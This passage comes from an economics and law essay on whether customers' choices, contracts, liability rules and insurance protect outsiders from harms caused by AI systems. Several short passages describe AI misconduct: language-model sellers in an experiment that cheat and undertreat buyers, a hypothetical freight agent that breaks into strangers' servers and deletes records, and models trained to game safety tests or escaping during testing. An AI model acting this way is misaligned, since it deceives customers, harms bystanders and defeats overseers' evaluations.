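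In that experiment the traders could express their concern only by refusing to trade, because no harmless version was on sale. AI customers are in a similar position if every system on the market poses about the same risk to strangers. If some stay away, a developer will see lower sales but won't learn from the price how much those customers would have paid for a safer system.

### When somebody else will make the sale anyway

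The 2013 mouse market and most of the experiments that followed it let each person trade only once per round. A trader who refused therefore usually prevented a harmful trade. Ziegler and colleagues argue that real markets are often different, because a seller who refuses a customer may leave the sale to a competitor. They call the excuse "if I don't do it, somebody else will" the "replacement logic".

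The experiment used markets with five buyers and five sellers. Every trade cancelled a vaccine donation that cost about €1.50. Each person could trade one unit per round in one version and three units in another. In the last version, any trader could serve the entire market alone, so no individual could reduce the number of cancelled donations by trading less. Everyone faced the same schedule of monetary gains from trade, so traders differed only in how much they cared about the vaccines.

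Some of the trades brought a tiny profit and did comparatively large harm. When each person could trade one unit, 16% of participants tried to make these trades, and when each could trade three, 32% did. When any one person could serve the whole market, 83% tried. The amount of trade in that market was statistically indistinguishable from what completely selfish people would have produced.

The participants stopped acting on their moral view of trading, but they didn't change it. On average, they rated trading as about equally inappropriate in all the markets.

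Ziegler and colleagues also tested whether the least scrupulous people had taken over the trading. They formed groups of people with similar, middling moral preferences and told them so. These groups behaved just as selfishly, which suggests that ordinary people were using the excuse that someone else would trade if they didn't. In further markets, participants who thought others were more likely to replace them also traded more.

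This matters for AI developers because a developer that has trained a model can serve a very large number of customers, given enough computing power, whereas a factory has limited capacity. A company's managers may expect that if they refuse to sell a facial recognition system to a government that wants to track its opponents, a rival will sell one instead. They may then conclude that refusing would lose them the contract and protect nobody. Tan's race has the same structure, and the experiment suggests that moral concern may restrain competitors in such a race as little as fear of their own losses does.

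The excuse is less convincing for customers. If the freight company declines the careless agent, there is one fewer on the internet, because the developer wasn't short of agents and the refusal doesn't free one up for another firm. But if the company's own customers want low prices, it can still argue that a rival with a cheaper agent could undercut it, win its contracts and do the same damage to brokers' servers.

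The excuse that somebody else would do it anyway doesn't always work, either. Ziegler and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment by Bartling and Özdemir in which people didn't use it when the selfish action was clearly immoral under a social norm. A strong norm among developers against selling certain systems might therefore hold even if they know somebody else would sell them. But disapproval alone isn't enough, because the participants in the vaccine markets also disapproved of what they were doing.

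### Language models as sellers

Companies increasingly let AI agents sell for them, and an agent may lack the scruples that made some human sellers honest. Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, put large language models into the credence-goods market that Dulleck and colleagues designed. Sellers again competed for buyers, but buyers and sellers met only once.

When language models played both buyer and seller and sellers had no liability, no trade succeeded. The sellers' models set aggressive prices and consistently intended to cheat, and the buyers' models didn't trust them. Humans trading with humans did much better because many sellers were honest and many buyers trusted them. Liability helped, but verifiability again did not.

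When human buyers faced language models as sellers, the market generally became less efficient but the sellers earned more. Worryingly, this gives firms a reason to use such agents even where the result is worse overall. In one version, Erlei gave the models data from earlier human markets. With verifiability, these models set sensible prices and attracted more buyers, then undertreated them on a large scale. Newer models may behave differently from those Erlei tested.

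The most hopeful result came when human sellers chose their agent's goal. Many chose an agent that maximised efficiency rather than one that served only the seller. When buyers could see this choice, they moved in large numbers to sellers with less selfish agents, and the market became very efficient even without liability. When buyers couldn't see it, the gains disappeared. A seller can show customers his agent's written goal even though he can't prove his own honesty.

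Only a buyer or seller could lose anything in these markets, so "efficient" meant best for the two of them together. An outcome that is efficient in this sense can be very bad for others. In the earlier constructed variant with a cheap and a careful agent, a selling agent that aimed to maximise the combined gains of buyer and seller would supply the cheap version every time. The developer would attract customers by publishing that goal.

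A developer could also write a goal that includes outsiders. It might instruct its agent to count a stranger's loss as heavily as a customer's, and publish the instruction. Buyers like those in the Swiss market might pay more for such an agent, while others might avoid it because it would sometimes put strangers first. Erlei's experiment doesn't test which effect would be larger.

None of the experiments described here combines the main features of the freight case, in which an AI agent acts for a buyer who can't judge its quality and somebody else suffers. In the studies of Dulleck and colleagues and of Erlei, quality is hard to judge but there is no bystander. The Swiss market has a bystander, but its buyers are people who normally know what they are buying. The AI sellers in *Toolflation* did harm people outside their contract with the developer, but those people were the buyers. Researchers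 could fill the gap fairly cheaply by adding to Erlei's market a third player who loses money whenever an agent chooses the cheap treatment for a hazardous task.

### From a known loss to an uncertain catastrophe

The experiments largely support the reply that customers care about other people. How much that concern protects outsiders from AI depends on how closely the harm resembles the one in the experiments, where a known person was certain to lose 60.

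Small, frequent harms from AI are fairly similar to the harms in the laboratory markets. If a company's AI agent overloads small websites, a customer can learn that each visit costs a website owner a few cents and that a gentler agent costs slightly more. Many customers might well choose the gentler agent, particularly if the developer sells both and labels them honestly. Harmless products keep a large market share only while they are cheap relative to the harm, so relying on customers' choices works best for precautions that cost little.

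The freight company knows much less. Nobody has told it that its agent may log in to strangers' servers or how much the strangers would lose, so it can't show consideration for a broker it has never had reason to think about. The harmless share in Switzerland held up when buyers had limited information, but that market still involved a single kind of harm of a fixed size.

Doubt can also serve as an excuse. Ziegler and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Exley in which people used uncertainty about a charity's impact as a reason not to give. They also cite a 2014 experiment by Falk and Szech in which almost a third of participants would pay to feel less decisive in causing a morally questionable outcome. A customer who wants a cheaper AI system despite predictions of catastrophe can use both kinds of excuse. Experts disagree enormously about the risk, so the customer can choose to believe a low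 estimate. And if a catastrophe did happen, nobody could trace it to that customer's subscription.

A buyer who pays 10 to spare a stranger a certain loss of 60 might pay a different amount to remove a one-in-a-million chance of a loss of 60 million, even though the expected harm is the same. She might pay less, because one in a million feels like zero, or much more, because a disaster of that size horrifies her. The experiments give no reason to prefer either guess, because every decision in them had a definite consequence if the researchers carried it out. The harms were real, and serious in the case of the leprosy patients, but no experimenter can put an actual catastrophe at stake.

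Students in a laboratory also give up their own money, while a purchasing manager spends an employer's. The manager might be more generous because the extra $2,500 for the lock comes from the company, or less generous because they have to justify the cost to people who can see no benefit to the company. Boycotts of real products can show how customers behave outside the laboratory, but the laboratory experiments provide little evidence either way about purchases by companies.

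Much of a shared risk would remain even if customers were very considerate. If 45% of the billion customers in the earlier example bought the careful system, equal to the harmless product's market share in the Swiss experiment, each customer's expected loss would fall only from 200 to 110.

Buyers who pay to avoid harming bystanders might not keep doing so. Ziegler and colleagues asked participants after trading how much they thought the others had cared about the vaccines when deciding alone. People who had been in the markets with several units per trader greatly underestimated how much the others had cared. They had taken others' trading as a sign of indifference, though many of those others had the same scruples and the same excuse for trading.

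## Field studies of industries where buyer and seller gain at others' expense

Economists have studied three industries in which customers pay an expert for a judgment and other people suffer if the expert is too lenient: vehicle emissions testing, environmental auditing and antibiotic prescribing. Car owners, factory managers and patients have more at stake than buyers and sellers in a laboratory, who risk small sums for an hour or two. Many of these customers also go back to the same expert for years.

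Most field research on credence goods concerns sellers who cheat their customers. *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) reviews many examples. In one Swiss study, a patient who needed no dental treatment visited 180 dentists, and 50 of them recommended some. Such a patient would prefer a more honest dentist, but the owner of a polluting car that passes its emissions test has no similar reason to want a more honest inspector.

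### Emissions tests that drivers want to pass

Many American states require drivers to have their cars' emissions tested, and most of these states license private garages to do it. If a garage passes a car that should fail, the owner avoids paying for repairs, which can be expensive, but people nearby are exposed to the car's carbon monoxide and other pollutants. The garage gains too, because a satisfied owner may come back for servicing and repairs worth thousands of dollars a year.

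*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) cites the economist Thomas Hubbard's 2002 finding that California drivers were more likely to return to garages that had passed their cars at inspection. It also cites his 1998 study and later ones from Mexico and New York, which together suggest that garages fraudulently pass 20% to 50% of the cars that should fail.

Bennett, Pierce and colleagues asked whether competition makes garages more lenient. They used the results of 28 million tests at 11,423 garages in New York State from 2007 to 2010. The state fixes the price of a test, so garages can't attract customers by charging less. For each garage, they counted the others within 0.2 miles, about two city blocks, and found 1.6 on average. They compared pass rates, adjusting for each car's make, model, age and mileage and for the neighbourhood.

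Each additional competing garage was associated with a rise of about 0.09 percentage points in a car's chance of passing. Since only 7% of cars failed, this means that slightly more than one in 100 failing cars would pass instead. Garages had good reason to worry about losing customers, because an owner whose car failed was 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year.

Competition between garages probably raised pass rates by encouraging cheating, rather than because garages in busy places tested cleaner cars. The test reads a car's onboard computer. A mechanic can erase the stored faults, but the computer then shows some of its own checks as incomplete until the owner has driven the car for a while. The rules allowed two incomplete checks for cars from model years 1996 to 2000 and only one for newer cars, so cheating was easier on the older cars. Each extra competitor raised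 the pass rate of the older cars by about 0.25 points and had almost no effect on that of the newer ones.

Competition made garages more lenient only where customers might go elsewhere. Facilities that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as a city's police cars, did not become more lenient when there were more garages nearby. Competition also did not raise the pass rate of luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch garages. New garages, which had few regular customers, responded to competition more strongly than established ones.

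Bennett, Pierce and colleagues estimate that at least 39,000 more tests would have ended in failure over the four years if no garage had faced a competitor within 0.2 miles. They suggest that the extra pollution equalled that of about a million more cars, but this figure is much less reliable. It relies on the worst 1% of cars producing about 20% of all emissions, or 20 times the average per car. Even if all 39,000 cars polluted that much, they would equal 780,000 average ones. If they were instead typical of the worst 5%, which produce half of all emissions, they would equal 390,000.

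The study has other limits. The researchers inferred cheating from pass rates instead of observing it. They say they can't prove that competition caused the leniency, since garages choose where to open. Fixed prices also leave garages few other ways to compete, so the effect might be smaller where they can offer a discount instead of a false pass.

### Auditors whom the polluter pays

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential for pollution must send the regulator an environmental audit every year. Under the usual system, each factory chooses and pays its own auditor. The factory is the auditor's customer, and the people who breathe its smoke or live downstream are outside the contract.

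Factories paid about $480 on average for an audit, but an honest audit of a typical textile plant would have cost around $800. This suggests that some auditors skipped required measurements. The factories had little reason to pay for readings that might get them into trouble, much as the freight company had little reason to pay for a lock that mostly protected strangers.

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system. They randomly chose about half of 473 factories for a two-year reform. They also randomly assigned auditors to these factories, rather than letting the factories choose. The auditors received a fixed fee of about $900 from a central fund, so a factory could not reward a favourable report. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth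 of the readings. In the second year, the most accurate auditors earned $1,050 per audit and the least accurate $700.

The engineers also visited some factories in the usual system and found that the audits there were badly wrong. Auditors reported that only 7% of these factories exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found that 59% did. Auditors seem to have favoured numbers just under the limit (defined in the table as 75% to 100% of it), which would look acceptable without being suspiciously good.

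| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Particle readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings just under the limit, according to engineers | 19% | 14% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | 5% |

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution under the reformed one. These firms told the truth more often when the factory no longer paid them and somebody might check their work, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

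About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings typically vary) lower among factories in the reformed group than among those in the usual system. Most of the difference was in water pollution, and air pollution hardly changed. A few very dirty factories in the usual system also accounted for much of the difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1% of readings, it fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

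Only the worst polluters cleaned up, and the share of readings within the legal limit did not rise significantly. This is probably because plants had little to fear from an accurate report unless they polluted far above the limit. When its inspectors found a reading more than ten times the limit, the regulator issued a closure warning or cut off the plant's utilities more than 70% of the time. For readings less than 1.5 times the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time.

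Factories were randomly assigned to the reform, so this is the strongest causal evidence from the three industries. But the trial tested the changes as a package, so we can't tell how much each one contributed. The accuracy bonus probably helped, since reported pollution in the reformed group jumped when the bonus began. Two years may also be too short to tell whether the auditors and engineers would eventually start colluding. Duflo and colleagues put the cost of the reform at about $1,300 per factory and its benefits at $7,300, but they call these numbers "far from definitive".

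### Antibiotics for colds

Every use of an antibiotic helps resistant bacteria spread, which makes later infections harder to treat in other people. Most colds and sore throats are viral, so antibiotics do nothing for them. But a patient often can't be sure an infection is viral, and the drugs usually have no side effects, so many patients want them just in case. A doctor who refuses may seem not to take the illness seriously.

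Bennett, Hung and Lauderdale (2015), in *Health Care Competition and Antibiotic Use in Taiwan*, studied insurance claims from 200,000 patients between 1997 and 2005. Taiwan's public insurer sets the fees, and patients pay less than $5 for a visit, so doctors compete on things other than price. The researchers measured competition in each township with an index that equals 1 if a single provider treats every patient and approaches 0 if many small providers share them.

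A township at the 75th percentile of competition typically had two more hospitals and 49 more clinics than one at the 25th percentile, and its antibiotic use was 6.6% higher. The pattern remained after adjustments for population density and death rates, and in comparisons that held the patient, the doctor or the diagnosis constant. Antibiotic use was also associated with patient retention, which suggests that doctors prescribed the drugs partly to stop patients from going elsewhere.

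In early 2000, more than 30% of outpatient visits in Taiwan ended with an antibiotic prescription. In February 2001, Taiwan began to require more evidence of a bacterial infection before doctors prescribed antibiotics for colds and similar illnesses, and the insurer audited doctors who prescribed them often. Antibiotic use fell by 16% in 2002 and another 4% by 2005. More competition was still associated with more prescribing under the stricter rule, but less strongly than before.

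This evidence is less conclusive than the Gujarat trial. Crowded townships differ from rural ones in many ways, and the adjustments may have missed some. The 2001 rule applied to the whole country, so there was no comparison group of doctors still under the old rule. Officials had also debated the change in public for a year, so doctors may have changed their behaviour before the rule took effect. The study measures prescriptions but not how much resistance they caused.

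One Health Trust (2015) also found that antibiotic prescribing was higher in areas with more doctors' offices per person. Urgent care and retail clinics strengthened this link in wealthier areas but weakened it in poorer ones, where they took the place of ordinary doctors' offices.

### Customers whose own wishes protect others

Patients may not want unnecessary antibiotics as much as doctors think. *Antibiotic Regulation and Physician Ownership* (2023), an unpublished paper, analyses more than 10 million visits in Taiwan for viral infections of the nose and throat, and concludes that doctors are the main cause of unnecessary prescribing. Doctors prescribed antibiotics in 12% of these visits, and patients were less likely to return after being prescribed them. Doctors who owned their practices or dispensed drugs were more likely to prescribe antibiotics, and they prescribed more doses when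 the profit margin was higher.

If this is right, customer pressure in Taiwan benefited outsiders, since doctors who prescribed useless antibiotics lost patients. The two Taiwanese studies could both be correct. Bennett, Hung and Lauderdale looked at all kinds of outpatient visits, and a patient may welcome an antibiotic for an ear infection but resent one for a cold. They also note that competition could reduce antibiotic use among patients who don't want the drugs.

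The remedy depends on the cause. If patients demand the drugs, telling them more about what they are getting may not help. But if doctors sell useless drugs to unwilling patients, both the patients and the public lose, and the usual protections for buyers of credence goods would also protect everyone else. For example, a patient who could verify that her infection was viral would refuse the antibiotic for her own sake. Patients' reluctance alone evidently didn't prevent every prescription, though, since 12% of the visits still ended with one.

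Antibiotics are also a larger example of customers protecting strangers. Albert, an economist at the US Department of Justice, points out that antibiotics limit the spread of treatable infections as well as encouraging resistance. A patient with a contagious bacterial infection wants to be cured, and the people she would have infected benefit without paying. Antibiotics have greatly reduced treatable infections in this way, without patients having to care about anyone else. This strongly supports the reply that safety bought by customers can protect outsiders.

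Governments and insurers often pay much of the bill, so customer pressure is only part of this example. The effect on other people also depends on an accurate diagnosis, because an antibiotic protects them if the patient has a contagious bacterial infection but only adds to resistance if she has a cold.

Even in Gujarat, some factories seem to have valued accurate audits. Duflo and colleagues cite some evidence, from another of their studies, that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more. A factory might want real measurements to find faults in its equipment, or to convince a regulator that its good results were genuine. But too few factories wanted accurate audits to make honest auditing the norm, since the average price of an audit was still lower than the cost of taking the measurements it was supposed to include.

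### Why protecting the customer wouldn't have been enough

Making experts liable to their customers can make them more lenient when customers want leniency. California's drivers can complain if a garage wrongly fails their car, and the garage may have to repay them. A driver whose car wrongly passes has lost nothing and won't complain. A garage that worries only about customer complaints therefore has an incentive to pass any doubtful car. Letting customers verify what they received doesn't help either, because drivers can already see that their car has passed.

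The measures that helped in these industries gave power to someone other than the customer. In Gujarat, a central fund paid the auditors, and independent engineers checked their work. In Taiwan, the insurer audited doctors. In New York, competition stopped affecting the results for cars that faced the stricter limit on incomplete checks, though this may be partly because those cars were newer.

Laws against the harm weren't enough to stop it. In 2010, New York carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits of garages, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. Gujarat could already ban auditors who filed false reports. Garages and auditors stayed lenient because customers regularly rewarded them for it and the authorities only occasionally punished them.

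### How well the comparison fits AI

The comparison fits best when an AI customer wants the harmful behaviour, as in the theoretical case of conflicting interests. A government that wants facial recognition to track its opponents resembles a driver looking for a lenient garage, and the New York results suggest that a new developer with few customers would be the most tempted to supply the technology. More competition could then increase harm to outsiders, even while it gives customers better products.

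Outsiders also can't see how carefully a developer has tested its system, just as people on the street can't see whether a car driving by deserved to pass its emissions test. Sellers can cheat on such tests. Volkswagen's cars contained devices that detected when a test was under way and changed how the car ran, according to Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat*. The article also describes a study that used more reliable emissions data from outside the laboratory and linked fiercer competition among carmakers to more cheating. A developer could similarly train a model to do well on familiar safety tests without making it safer elsewhere.

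The Gujarat trial is the most useful of these studies for anyone designing audits of AI. A developer that chooses and pays its own evaluators is in the same position as a factory under the usual system. Random assignment, payment from a central fund and repeat tests could work for AI too. The repeat tests would have to be hard for the model to recognise, just as the engineers' visits were unannounced.

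However, a freight company that rents an AI agent has different motives from a driver who wants a false pass. The driver buys the test only because the law requires it, and chooses a garage for its leniency. The freight company only wants its table of prices, so competition won't reward a developer for harming the customs broker, but it may reward one for saving money on precautions. Gujarat's auditors competed in this way when they charged too little to cover the cost of their measurements. The emissions and antibiotic studies provide little evidence about this kind of cost-cutting because the authorities fixed prices.

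Harm from AI is also harder to measure. In New York, one more competitor meant roughly one more pass in every 1,100 tests, and the researchers could detect this small effect only because they had millions of similar tests. In Gujarat, the engineers could measure the same pollutants at the same place, typically ten days after the auditor. But an AI agent may break into a stranger's server once, in circumstances that nobody can recreate. Checks like those in Gujarat would work better for frequent harms, such as agents overloading websites, than for rare disasters.

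Authorities can protect people more easily when they know roughly where those people are. A regulator can put a monitor downstream of a factory, because anyone the factory's waste harms is likely to be there. But nobody could have listed the customs broker among the people at risk from the freight company's agent.

All three industries also had standards before the researchers arrived. In Gujarat, the law set a limit of 150 milligrams of particles per cubic metre of air, and a factory that broke it could lose its electricity. Honest audits reduced pollution because the regulator could act on them. An honest audit of an AI developer may change little if no rule sets a limit on risk or a penalty for exceeding it.

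These harms built up gradually, which left time to respond. Taiwan's officials tightened the rules after seeing alarming rates of antibiotic resistance, and prescribing fell over the following years. The same approach could work for AI systems that do a little damage every day, but not for a catastrophe that happens before anyone has measured the problem.

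## What contracts, insurance policies and laws say about outsiders

In Hay and Spier's model, customers who have to pay for the harm a product does to other people press its developer to make it safer. Whether customers of AI developers have to pay depends first on statutes and court decisions, which determine whether an injured outsider has a claim, and against whom. The contract between developer and customer then determines which of them bears the cost, unless an insurer has agreed to pay it.

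### What developers and customers promise each other

An AI developer's standard terms mainly limit what it owes its own customers. They also contain indemnities, in which one party promises to cover the other's losses, including losses from outsiders' claims. The table compares four contracts. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* and the May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement, which a newer version replaced in January 2026, are for businesses. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) and OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) are mainly for individuals.

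| Contract | Cap on what the developer owes the customer | Outsiders' claims the developer covers | Outsiders' claims the customer covers | Rights for an injured outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, business | 12 months' fees | Intellectual property | Claims over the customer's inputs or prohibited uses | None |
| OpenAI, business (May 2025) | 12 months' payments | Intellectual property | Claims over the customer's content, applications or breaches of the agreement | None, and the agreement says so |
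| Anthropic, consumer | Six months' payments or $100, whichever is greater | None | Claims arising from use of the system or from its actions | None |
| OpenAI, consumer | 12 months' payments or $100, whichever is greater | None | Claims arising from use, if the customer is a business or organisation | None |

xAI's consumer terms of April 2026 also set the cap at $100 or the fees paid, whichever is greater, according to Loyal Agents, which compares AI companies' terms. Its business terms of August 2026, which ConductAtlas quotes, limited what customers could claim from xAI over intellectual property to the remedies in a single section.

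These contracts protect customers much less than the liability to customers in Dulleck and Kerschbamer's theorem would. Suppose the freight company paid $6,000 in fees last year, and its agent deletes $50,000 worth of the company's own records. Under either business contract, the company could recover at most $6,000 through an ordinary claim for breach, and it might get nothing, because Anthropic excludes damages for lost data and supplies its services "as is". Customers who bear most of their own losses have a strong reason to leave a developer whose agents damage their files, but they lack that reason if the agents damage only other people's files.

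Copyright owners are also outsiders, and in the two business contracts the developer promises to cover claims they bring. JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers* reports that Anthropic, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and several others had introduced such protection by the end of 2023, though generally not for users of free versions. Hay and Spier's model would predict this. A business that publishes a copy of someone's work can expect a lawsuit, so it has a reason to prefer a developer that will take on the risk. That developer then has a reason to stop its system from copying. If the owners of damaged servers could sue as easily as copyright owners, customers might ask developers to cover claims over break-ins too.

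The copyright promise also gives customers a reason to be careful. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), it doesn't apply if the customer disabled or ignored the relevant filters and safety features, or should have known that the output was likely to infringe. This resembles the rule in De Chiara and colleagues' model that the developer pays only if the expert has checked. A promise to cover break-ins could, for example, require that the customer had kept the agent's restrictions on accessing other people's servers turned on.

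OpenAI's service terms, updated in November 2026, make users responsible for the actions agents take on their behalf, and for giving agents clear instructions, setting limits and reviewing what they do. Anthropic's make consumers responsible for all of the system's actions, while warning that those actions may contain errors or may not "operate as you intended". A user can fairly be expected to check a purchase before an agent completes it, but the freight company had little chance of noticing a break-in on a stranger's server at night.

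### What a contract can't take from a stranger

The customs broker signed none of these contracts, so they don't bind it. Unlike the customers, it doesn't have to take its dispute to private arbitration, and a contractual cap of $6,000 doesn't limit its damages. If a court finds that the developer or the freight company wrongfully caused the broker a $50,000 loss, it can award the full amount.

The contract can still determine who ultimately pays. If the broker sues the freight company and wins $50,000, Anthropic's indemnity wouldn't cover the company, because the claim doesn't involve intellectual property. The company could try to recover some of the money by claiming Anthropic broke the contract, but because of the cap it would still have to pay at least $44,000 itself.

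If the broker sues the developer instead, the freight company may have to reimburse the developer. Anthropic's business terms require this if the claim relates to the company's inputs or to a prohibited use. The developer could argue that the claim relates to the company's instruction to collect shipping prices, which is an input. The company could answer that the agent's own behaviour caused the loss. OpenAI's 2025 agreement was worse for the customer because it prohibited uses that violate other people's rights and made the customer cover claims related to any use that broke the agreement. Both business contracts exempt indemnities from the liability cap, so the freight company could owe the whole $50,000 after paying $6,000 in fees.

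An indemnity is worth no more than the customer can pay. If the freight company had only $20,000, the developer would have to bear the other $30,000, which is how residual liability divides the loss. But the developer bears that share only if the law gives the broker a claim against it. If the broker has a claim only against the freight company, the broker gets $20,000 and the developer pays nothing.

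In Hay and Spier's model, passing the cost of liability to the customer does no harm if the customer can pay and can tell which agents are safe. If the customer can't tell, as in De Chiara and colleagues' model, having the customer indemnify the developer makes matters worse because it removes the developer's own financial stake in safety.

Some clauses protect outsiders indirectly. Anthropic's consumer terms forbid using its services to gain unauthorised access to any system, and OpenAI's forbid using output about a person to make important decisions about them, such as whether to hire them or give them a loan. OpenAI's 2025 business agreement let the company suspend a customer whose use created a credible risk of harm to a third party. Developers can enforce these rules faster than any court, but the people the rules protect can't demand that they do. Among outsiders, the two consumer contracts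 expressly give rights only to companies connected with the developers, such as their suppliers, which can rely on the limits on liability.

### What an injured outsider can claim

American courts no longer require victims to have a contract with a manufacturer before they can sue it. In *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916), New York's highest court let a driver sue the maker of a car with a defective wheel, although he had bought the car from a dealer. In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), the California Supreme Court extended strict product liability to bystanders. It reasoned that bystanders deserve, if anything, more protection than buyers, because buyers can inspect the product or choose a reputable manufacturer. This is close to the argument that customer pressure on AI developers does less to protect outsiders than customers.

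A bystander can bring two main kinds of claim. In a negligence claim, he must show that the defendant owed him a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused his injury. In a product liability claim, he must show that a defective product injured him. A pedestrian hit by a self-driving car could bring either or both.

The broker would have more difficulty. It would first have to find out whose agent deleted its records, and then show what the developer or the freight company should have done differently. Those companies hold the test results and logs that might prove this, and a court can usually order them to produce these only after the broker has worked out whom to sue. The defendants would also point out that the broker left a default password on its server, and in most states its own carelessness would reduce its damages.

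Courts generally don't award damages in negligence for purely financial losses, meaning those that don't follow from an injury to the victim or damage to the victim's property. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court applied this rule to businesses that were outsiders to the gas company, so they couldn't recover in negligence for the customers they lost when a huge gas leak emptied the surrounding neighbourhood. The usual justification for the rule is that financial losses can spread so widely that liability would have no sensible limit. The rule is a serious obstacle for victims of AI systems, because these systems work largely with information and money and the losses they cause are often purely financial.

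Deleted records fall somewhere in between, because courts have disagreed about whether electronic data counts as property. The main federal law on computer intrusion lets some victims sue, but it is aimed at people who intentionally gain access without authority. Neither the freight company nor the developer intended that. If an employee had guessed the password, the broker would have had a fairly simple case, because the employee would have meant to get in.

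Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* proposes two changes that address this gap. Courts would let victims recover for financial or emotional harm when a model's behaviour closely resembles a serious wrong committed by a person. These victims could also take the case to a jury without further evidence that the developer had been careless. Both changes would help the broker, because logging in to a stranger's server and deleting files would be wrong, and probably criminal, if a person did it.

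Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to strict liability partly because negligence takes more account of the benefits that AI brings to people who don't pay for it. Herbosch raises the same concern about self-driving cars. Ramakrishnan says the limits of product liability include its special focus on consumers' interests and its poor fit with models that a developer uses only internally. An agent that escapes during a test would illustrate the second problem, because the developer hasn't yet supplied a product to anyone.

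### The European Union's new rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. The 1985 rules still cover older products. The new directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and holds manufacturers liable for defects even if they weren't careless. Victims needn't have bought anything, and a contract can't limit or exclude the manufacturer's liability to them.

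The directive also makes claims easier to prove. Once a victim has presented a plausible case, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant doesn't comply, the court presumes the product was defective. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim has shown that the defect or link is likely. Someone injured by an AI system may therefore be able to win without explaining how the model works.

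But only natural persons can claim, and only for certain kinds of loss. The table applies these limits to hypothetical victims, assuming a defective AI system caused each loss.

| Victim | Can the victim claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| A cyclist injured by a self-driving car | Yes |
| A person whose family photographs an agent destroys | Yes |
| A customs brokerage whose business records an agent deletes | No, because it is a company and the data is professional |
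| A job applicant whom a biased system rejects | No, because discrimination alone isn't a covered loss |

The new directive therefore doesn't help the broker, even though customer pressure also fails to protect victims of this kind. The broker would need a claim under a member state's ordinary law on fault. The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have made fault easier to prove in cases involving AI, for companies as well as individuals. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. This leaves rules that are fairly generous to people who suffer physical injury but much less helpful to businesses and to anyone whose loss is purely financial.

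### American duties to report and duties to pay

Most recent US state laws on advanced AI require developers to publish or report information. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, creates similar duties. The state collects the fines under both laws, and neither gives an injured outsider a new claim for compensation.

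A fine can still make a developer more careful, since the developer pays the same amount whoever receives it. But these fines are for failing to publish, to report or to follow a published framework, and a developer could do all of that and still release an agent that damages strangers' servers. The incidents that California requires developers to report mainly involve death, injury or catastrophic risk, so the deletion of a week's records would probably not qualify. For larger accidents, the reports may help victims indirectly by revealing what the developer knew.

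Since January 2026, another Californian law, AB 316, has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The freight company therefore couldn't use the defence that the agent broke in autonomously. But the law doesn't create a new kind of claim, so to get compensation the broker would still have to prove carelessness, causation and a loss that the courts recognise.

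An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would exempt developers of the most advanced AI models from liability for critical harms they didn't cause intentionally or recklessly, provided they had published a safety and security protocol and a transparency report. Victims could then no longer win a claim by showing ordinary carelessness, so the bill would remove much of the incentive that negligence law gives developers to prevent such harms.

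The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* would go furthest in the other direction. It is a model bill, which has no legal force unless a state legislature adopts it. It would treat the most capable AI models as products under state law and their developers as manufacturers. If a defective model caused harm, any developer, distributor or deployer that helped to cause it would be jointly and severally liable, so the victim could collect the full amount from any one of them. Whoever paid could then recover a share from each of the others, which a court would set according to their contribution to the harm and knowledge of the risks.

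The model bill would void any contract clause that makes someone else cover the developer's liability under the bill. Its stated reason is that developers routinely pass liability to customers who can do little to test a model or prevent the harm. In the earlier example, the freight company would no longer have to reimburse the developer for the whole $50,000. If a court held the company responsible for a tenth of the harm, the company would pay $5,000 and the developer would pay the other $45,000, which would give the developer a reason to fix the agent. The developer could still raise its price to cover such losses, but it would keep the money it saved by preventing accidents.

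This ban applies even where two well-informed companies might have good reasons to put all of the risk on the customer, for example because the customer wants to use the model in an unusual and dangerous way that only it understands. Under the model bill, they would have to rely on a court to divide the loss sensibly afterwards. The bill partly allows for such cases, because a developer isn't treated as the manufacturer if somebody else altered the model in a way the developer couldn't reasonably have foreseen and that alteration caused the harm. Ordinary fine-tuning (further training for a particular use) doesn't count as such an alteration.

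Even this bill might not help the broker, because it doesn't define harm. Whether a victim can claim for deleted business records would depend on the state's existing law.

### Who insures against outsiders' claims

Liability insurance pays claims that other people make against the policyholder. If the freight company has such a policy and the broker wins its case, the insurer pays up to the policy's limit. This helps outsiders when the company that hurt them has little money. But the insurer owes nothing if the law gives the outsider no claim or the policy excludes that kind of harm.

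Most American businesses that want general protection buy commercial general liability insurance, which covers injuries to other people and damage to their property. Many insurers use standard wording from Verisk, an insurance data company. In January 2026 Verisk introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes libel, if the harm arises out of generative AI. A narrower one removes cover only for personal and advertising injury. Because the exclusions are optional, two companies that use the same AI agent may have quite different protection.

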